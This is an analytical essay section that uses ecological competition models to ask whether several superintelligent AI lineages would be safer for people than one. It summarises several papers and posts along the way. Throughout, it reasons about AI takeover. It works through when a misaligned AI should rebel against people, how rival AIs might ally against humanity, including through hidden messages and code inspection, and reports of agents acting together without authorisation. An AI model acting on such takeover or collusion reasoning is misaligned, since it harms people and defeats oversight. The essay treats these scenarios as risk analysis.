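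Lo and Zhao also assume that copies fail together but decide separately whether to help. This combination is odd, because copies with the same weights may well behave alike. If all instances of a lineage make the same choice in each cycle, the lineage can no longer contain a mixture of aligned and unaligned instances, so selection favours either full alignment or none. With perfect targeting and the shock probability and cost used above, it favours full alignment only if the lineage's own restoration is below 0.16 of what people supply. If instances act separately, some alignment persists until that ratio reaches 0.53.

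The parameters are unknown, and the least certain is how often a whole lineage fails. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations from ranges they consider illustrative, with no self-restoration and no normal rewards. The aligned share exceeded what people need in 2.4 per cent of them. This is not an estimate of the chance of survival, because the ranges are guesses. The figure rose to 99.7 per cent when they allowed more frequent shocks, lower costs, more accurate targeting and a smaller f_req together, and to 36 per cent when they added a normal reward of 20 per cent to the original ranges. The worked case above uses the highest shock probability in the original ranges, so it is fairly favourable to people.

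Most of the results also assume that AI lineages adopt the winning mix immediately. In simulations that started with mostly aligned populations, the average took 600 to 2,200 AI generations to approach its long-run value. At 50 AI generations per human generation, that is about 12 to 45 human generations. The shock rate, the cost of helping and the ability to self-restore can't be expected to stay constant for nearly that long.

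## Judging whether several AI rivals are safer for people than one

The AI lineages in Lo and Zhao's model outgrow each other, but they never fight or make deals. People who disagree about whether several powerful AI systems would be safer than one mostly disagree about fighting and deals. In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call a future unipolar if a single superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) shapes it, and multipolar if several do. In the competition model, positions on which future is safer become claims about a, the harm one unit of AI does to people; b, the harm AI lineages do to each other; or K, the size each lineage could reach alone.

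### What rivalry among the lineages is worth

In this example, people are the focal population, every carrying capacity is 1, and a is 0.4. By the general condition for a focal population, people survive if the load on them stays below 1.

| AI lineages | Load on people if b = 0.5 | Load on people if b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
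| 100 | 0.79 | 40 |

When the harm between lineages, b, is 0.5, the load stays below 0.8, so people survive any number of lineages. When b is zero, three lineages are enough to exclude people, even though each one affects people exactly as before. Exclusion doesn't require b to fall all the way to zero. With five lineages, people are excluded once b falls below 0.25.

Both columns rise with the number of lineages, but each new row also adds another carrying capacity, so the table doesn't show that a single AI is safest. Suppose instead that the world can support 3 units of AI in total. One lineage with all 3 units puts a load of 1.2 on people and excludes them. Three lineages with a capacity of 1 each, harming each other by 0.5, settle at 0.5 each and put a load of 0.6 on people. If they stop harming each other, the load returns to 1.2. Splitting a fixed capacity among several lineages therefore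 protects people only while those lineages harm each other.

The model treats b, the strength of competition, as a fixed property of the species, like the overlap between two diets. But an AI system, unlike a grass shading its neighbour, might decide to stop sabotaging a rival, and b could drop suddenly. The equations also leave out strategy, bargaining, violence, and the possibility that people side with some lineages against others.

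### The case for safety in numbers

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, meaning that it shares humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 10 per cent chance that it is aligned. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned, and people might also join a coalition with systems that aren't, as small states do in international politics. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several superintelligences are safer than one, because people are less likely to lose all their power.

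How much safer depends on how many allies people need. With 20 independent systems, the chances are:

| Aligned systems needed, out of 20 | Chance of having at least that many |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 4% |

People do better with two to four systems than with one. If they need a quarter of the systems on their side, they do worse. The table also assumes that each system's alignment is independent of the others'. If all the developers use similar training methods, one flaw in those methods could misalign every system, and 20 systems would then offer little more safety than one.

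*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, gives further reasons to prefer several AIs. Systems with different goals may cancel out each other's effects on people. One AI may block another's attempt to exterminate people because it expects the other to gain more from their extinction, or it may be too busy with its rivals to bother with people. Even well-meaning systems make mistakes, such as drugging everyone to make them happy, and other systems can correct them. In the model, these arguments mean that *a* is lower when an AI has rivals than when it is alone.

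Wu defines multi-AI competition as a situation in which no system can destroy or control another. This definition includes much of the stability, so the comparison is between one dominant AI and a balance of power that has already proved durable.

The economist Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, reaches a similar ranking without assuming that any AI is friendly. His superintelligence does not care about human welfare and takes as much as it can. But if people can move to another AI's territory, an AI that takes too much drives away the people who produce what it wants. Suppose people produce 100 a year, a rival would let them keep 70, and moving would cost them 20. Moving would leave them with 50, so the local AI can take up to 50 before they go.

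A single AI can take more than one with rivals, but if it is patient it still leaves people enough to keep producing. An AI with no long-term stake in people would steal from them. Even then, people can threaten to produce only what they need to survive, so that the AI has to pay in advance if it wants more. People's welfare falls with each of these steps. The worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI or leave, and the AI ignores the future.

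Moving only helps if the rivals set their terms separately. If all of them agree to take 90, people have nowhere better to go.

### Would rival AIs ally against people?

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a forum post, argues that AI systems whose goals conflict with each other's as well as with ours would still ally against people. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can.) The post responds to the proposal that people could have AI systems police each other, on the grounds that systems that don't share human goals probably don't share each other's either.

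The post first describes some exotic ways superintelligences might cooperate. If good reasoners all come to reason alike, each could predict what the others will do and act on a deal they never discussed. They could inspect each other's code, or jointly build a successor whose goals are a weighted mixture of their own. They could also hide messages in ordinary text.

According to the post, none of this is necessary, because the powerful can negotiate with each other faster than they can with the weak. For example, a tribe might try to play two colonising nations off against each other by making one of them a sensible offer. Before that nation next meets the tribe, it meets its enemy many times, and each time it can try to trade the tribe's offer for something better. Eventually the two nations find a deal they both prefer, and the tribe isn't there to object.

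In the historical parallel of European colonialism, people were generally no safer because their colonisers were rivals. The European powers fought each other for centuries and still divided up much of Africa, Asia and the Americas, often cutting their local allies out of the settlement. Siam is a more hopeful case, since it stayed independent between British Burma and French Indochina, although it gave up territory to both.

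The colonial case also shows that rivals can form an alliance without making peace, since the powers agreed about other people's land and went on fighting about the rest. In the model, such a deal raises a and leaves b unchanged. With b at 0.5, people can withstand any number of lineages when a is 0.4, but ten lineages are enough to exclude them when a is 0.55.

A related objection to relying on a balance of power is that the number of AI factions does not matter if the systems have different goals from people and are willing to work together. What matters then is how their total numbers and resources compare with humanity's. In the table, too, the load on people is always *a* times the total amount of AI, so rivalry helps only by holding that total down.

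A reply to the forum post reverses the argument. AI systems that are partly aligned with people would have something in common, so they could form a natural coalition with humanity at its centre. Misaligned systems could form a coalition too, but only out of necessity, like the Axis powers in the Second World War. The two disagree mostly because the post assumes that no AI cares about people at all, while the reply assumes that some do.

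The model can show how much harm a few friendly systems would have to withstand. Suppose three lineages each harm people by 0.4 and leave each other alone, which is enough to exclude people. A fourth lineage helps people by 0.3 and harms each of the three by 0.5. If each of the three harms it by 0.2, it settles at 0.57, the others fall to 0.71, and the net load on people is 0.69, which they can survive. If each harms it by 0.4, their combined load on it is 1.2, so it and people both die out, even though it could survive against any one of the three alone.

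*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) conjectures that if even one of several AIs has something to gain from seizing power, it could destabilise the whole system. If each AI independently has a 10 per cent chance of having such an incentive, the chance that at least one does rises from 10 per cent with one AI to 65 per cent with ten. In the thought experiment about allies, by contrast, each extra system was another chance of a friend. Whether more AIs make people safer therefore depends on whether a few friends can protect them or one enemy can ruin them. The conjecture is unproven, and the paper's formal results cover only one AI facing one human authority. An AI that starts a conflict may also lose it.

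In 2026, investigators reported that AI agents had acted together in ways nobody had authorised. Those agents all came from one developer, so the reports are weak evidence about alliances between rival lineages.

### Deals and wars

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that AIs can't avoid conflict by bargaining. Both sides in a war would normally do better to agree on the likely result without fighting. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 that they sometimes don't because each side may hide its strength and bluff about it, and because a side that expects to grow stronger can't credibly promise to keep a deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both problems apply to superintelligences. The one that lags behind has no reason to make concessions, because the leader can accept them and attack anyway.

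If that is right, AIs will find it hard to maintain an alliance against people, but they will also fight each other. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that people could become civilian casualties of a long war, and that if such wars are likely enough, gambling on one AI might be safer. If the AIs can make binding deals, people may be spared the war, but the AIs may also agree to take what people have. People are safest if the AIs can agree not to fight but can't agree on taking what people have, and no argument in this debate gives a strong reason to expect that combination.

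The competition equations misrepresent war between lineages. In them, conflict can only help people, because it reduces the lineages' numbers. Representing crossfire requires adding a harm to people for each pair of lineages, like the higher-order interactions in Sidhom and Galla's communities. With five lineages and b = 0.5, each lineage has a population of one third, and there are ten pairs. If each pair adds a harm of β times the product of its two populations, the load on people is 0.67 + 1.11β. People are lost if this load exceeds 1, which happens when β exceeds 0.3, although they would easily survive the lineages' ordinary competition alone.

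### Rebellions that come too early

On another view, rivalry would make AI systems attack people before the systems are ready. Suppose an AI wants to control everything and knows that the others do too. Waiting makes it stronger, but also gives new rivals time to appear. Its chance of gaining control is roughly its chance of defeating people divided by the number of AIs that would then fight for control, if each is equally likely to win.

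If an AI's chance of defeating people starts at 1 per cent and doubles every year, while the number of AIs starts at one and grows by half every year, its best plan is to wait about six and a half years. By then it is certain to defeat people, but there are about 15 contenders, so its chance of final control is nearly 7 per cent. If the two growth rates are swapped, its chance of defeating people after one year is 1.5 per cent, but there are two contenders, so its chance of final control has dropped to 0.75 per cent and keeps falling. Its best plan is then to attack immediately, with a 1 per cent chance of success. An AI that improves slowly is therefore more likely to rebel early and fail, which would give people a series of warnings.

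Rival AIs might also help people. If defeating humanity would give the winner a decisive advantage over the other AIs, each has a reason to help people stop whichever rival is closest to succeeding, and then the next one.

This argument is only partly reassuring. Unless people learn from failed attempts and improve their defences, a hundred independent attempts with a 1 per cent chance each have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success. The argument also assumes that no AI would settle for a share, which in the model means that b is so far above 1 that no two lineages can coexist. Two AIs that would each accept half have a reason to wait and attack together, provided they trust each other afterwards. The jointly built successor in the forum post is meant to solve that problem, but striking first might bring so large an advantage that neither AI would risk waiting.

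### Whether competition ends with one survivor

If competition leaves only one AI, people can't rely on there being several. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work out when that happens in a model with a leader and a follower. The leader attacks as soon as it can, and the follower defends itself as soon as it can. A single AI remains if

attack time < lag + defence time

The lag is how far the follower is behind the leader. The time it takes an AI to become capable of attacking does not affect the outcome, because it is the same for both. With an attack time of 100, a defence time of 50 and a lag of 51, the leader wins by 1, because the follower would complete its defence at 101. If scarce computing power lengthens attack and defence by half, to 150 and 75, and the lag stays the same, the follower completes its defence with 24 to spare. If attacks take days and followers are months behind, as in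 one of the paper's examples, the chance of a single survivor is at least 92 per cent.

The more AIs there are, the less likely it is that the leading one can defeat all the others. If it has a 90 per cent chance against each of ten rivals, and the results are independent, it beats all ten only 35 per cent of the time. It also risks sanctions from the survivors if it fails, and it may not know whether it is ahead. This doesn't make it wise to build more superintelligences, because, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out, more projects also make it harder to agree not to build dangerous AI, or to detect and disable it in time.

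*Godlike Causal Eventuality*, a post by an author who uses the name ninjahawk, makes the bolder claim that competition between superintelligences leaves exactly one, the first to cross a critical threshold of capability. The post combines older ideas, including the tendency of AIs with almost any goal to gather resources, the possibility that an AI could speed up its own improvement, and competitive exclusion from the Lotka–Volterra model. It describes ten simulation scripts and 23 confirmed findings. The manuscript behind it dates from May 2026, and no journal has reviewed it.

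Lotka–Volterra competition doesn't always leave a single survivor. Competitors whose needs differ enough coexist, and AI lineages may depend on different chips, customers and countries. The single survivor presumably results from the added assumption that greater capability speeds further gains in capability. Simulations can show what follows from that assumption, but they can't confirm that it will hold for real AI systems.

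In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, an essay he calls highly speculative, Millidge (2026) argues that several AIs are more likely than a single dominant one. He thinks a leader is unlikely to improve fast enough to leave the rest behind, because extra intelligence brings less than proportional gains, hardware takes time to build, and the leading systems are closely matched. He also argues that rivals would combine against one that pulled ahead. For Millidge too, much depends on whether attack is easier than defence.

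In the competition equations, people can survive alongside a single remaining AI lineage, because the load on them is then only a, or 0.4. But the equations keep each lineage's capacity fixed, and a lineage that won a war would probably take over the losers' chips and power stations. If its capacity grew from 1 to 5, the load would rise to 2 and people would die out.

### Harm without an alliance or a war

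*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI systems could displace people without plotting or fighting. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because they depend on them. Firms need workers, workers have money to spend, and governments need taxpayers. Labour has received about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. If AI does the work, most of that money goes elsewhere, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

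A company that keeps people in charge of every decision loses to one that hands decisions to faster and cheaper systems, and states face the same pressure. The winners can then use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the process harder to stop. Hendrycks has a similar worry about natural selection, and Millidge lists the erosion of human values by competition among the risks of a world with many AIs. If they are right, more rivals could make things worse, because any that slowed down for people's sake would lose to the others.

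Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people stay rich but lose influence. Suppose people start with 95 per cent of all income and their income grows by 2 per cent a year, while income controlled by AI systems grows by 20 per cent. After 20 years people are about 49 per cent richer, but their share of income has fallen to 42 per cent. A Lotka–Volterra model that counts people would show no harm, since their numbers could stay the same or rise.

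In the absolute kind, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. The model can represent this competition as growth in the lineages' carrying capacities. With a = 0.4, b = 0.5 and five lineages, people are lost once each lineage's capacity exceeds 1.5. As the number of lineages grows, this threshold approaches 1.25. Rivalry fails to protect people here even though the lineages harm each other as much as before and each unit of AI does people no more harm.

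This conflicts with Thompson's view that competition protects people because the rivals want what people produce. Both views can be right at different times. The protection Thompson describes lasts while people's output is worth more to an AI than the land and power it could take from them. Even a patient AI with no rivals has no reason to keep people productive if machines would produce more with the same resources. The disagreement is therefore largely about how long people will have something to sell, which the number of AIs doesn't determine.

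*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. These two trends may conflict, because AI still depends on people to run chip factories and power grids, and a decline in the institutions behind them could also hold back its growth. In the model, the lineages' carrying capacities would then stop rising, perhaps before they reached the level that excludes people. How much this protects people depends on how soon machines can maintain the factories and grids themselves.
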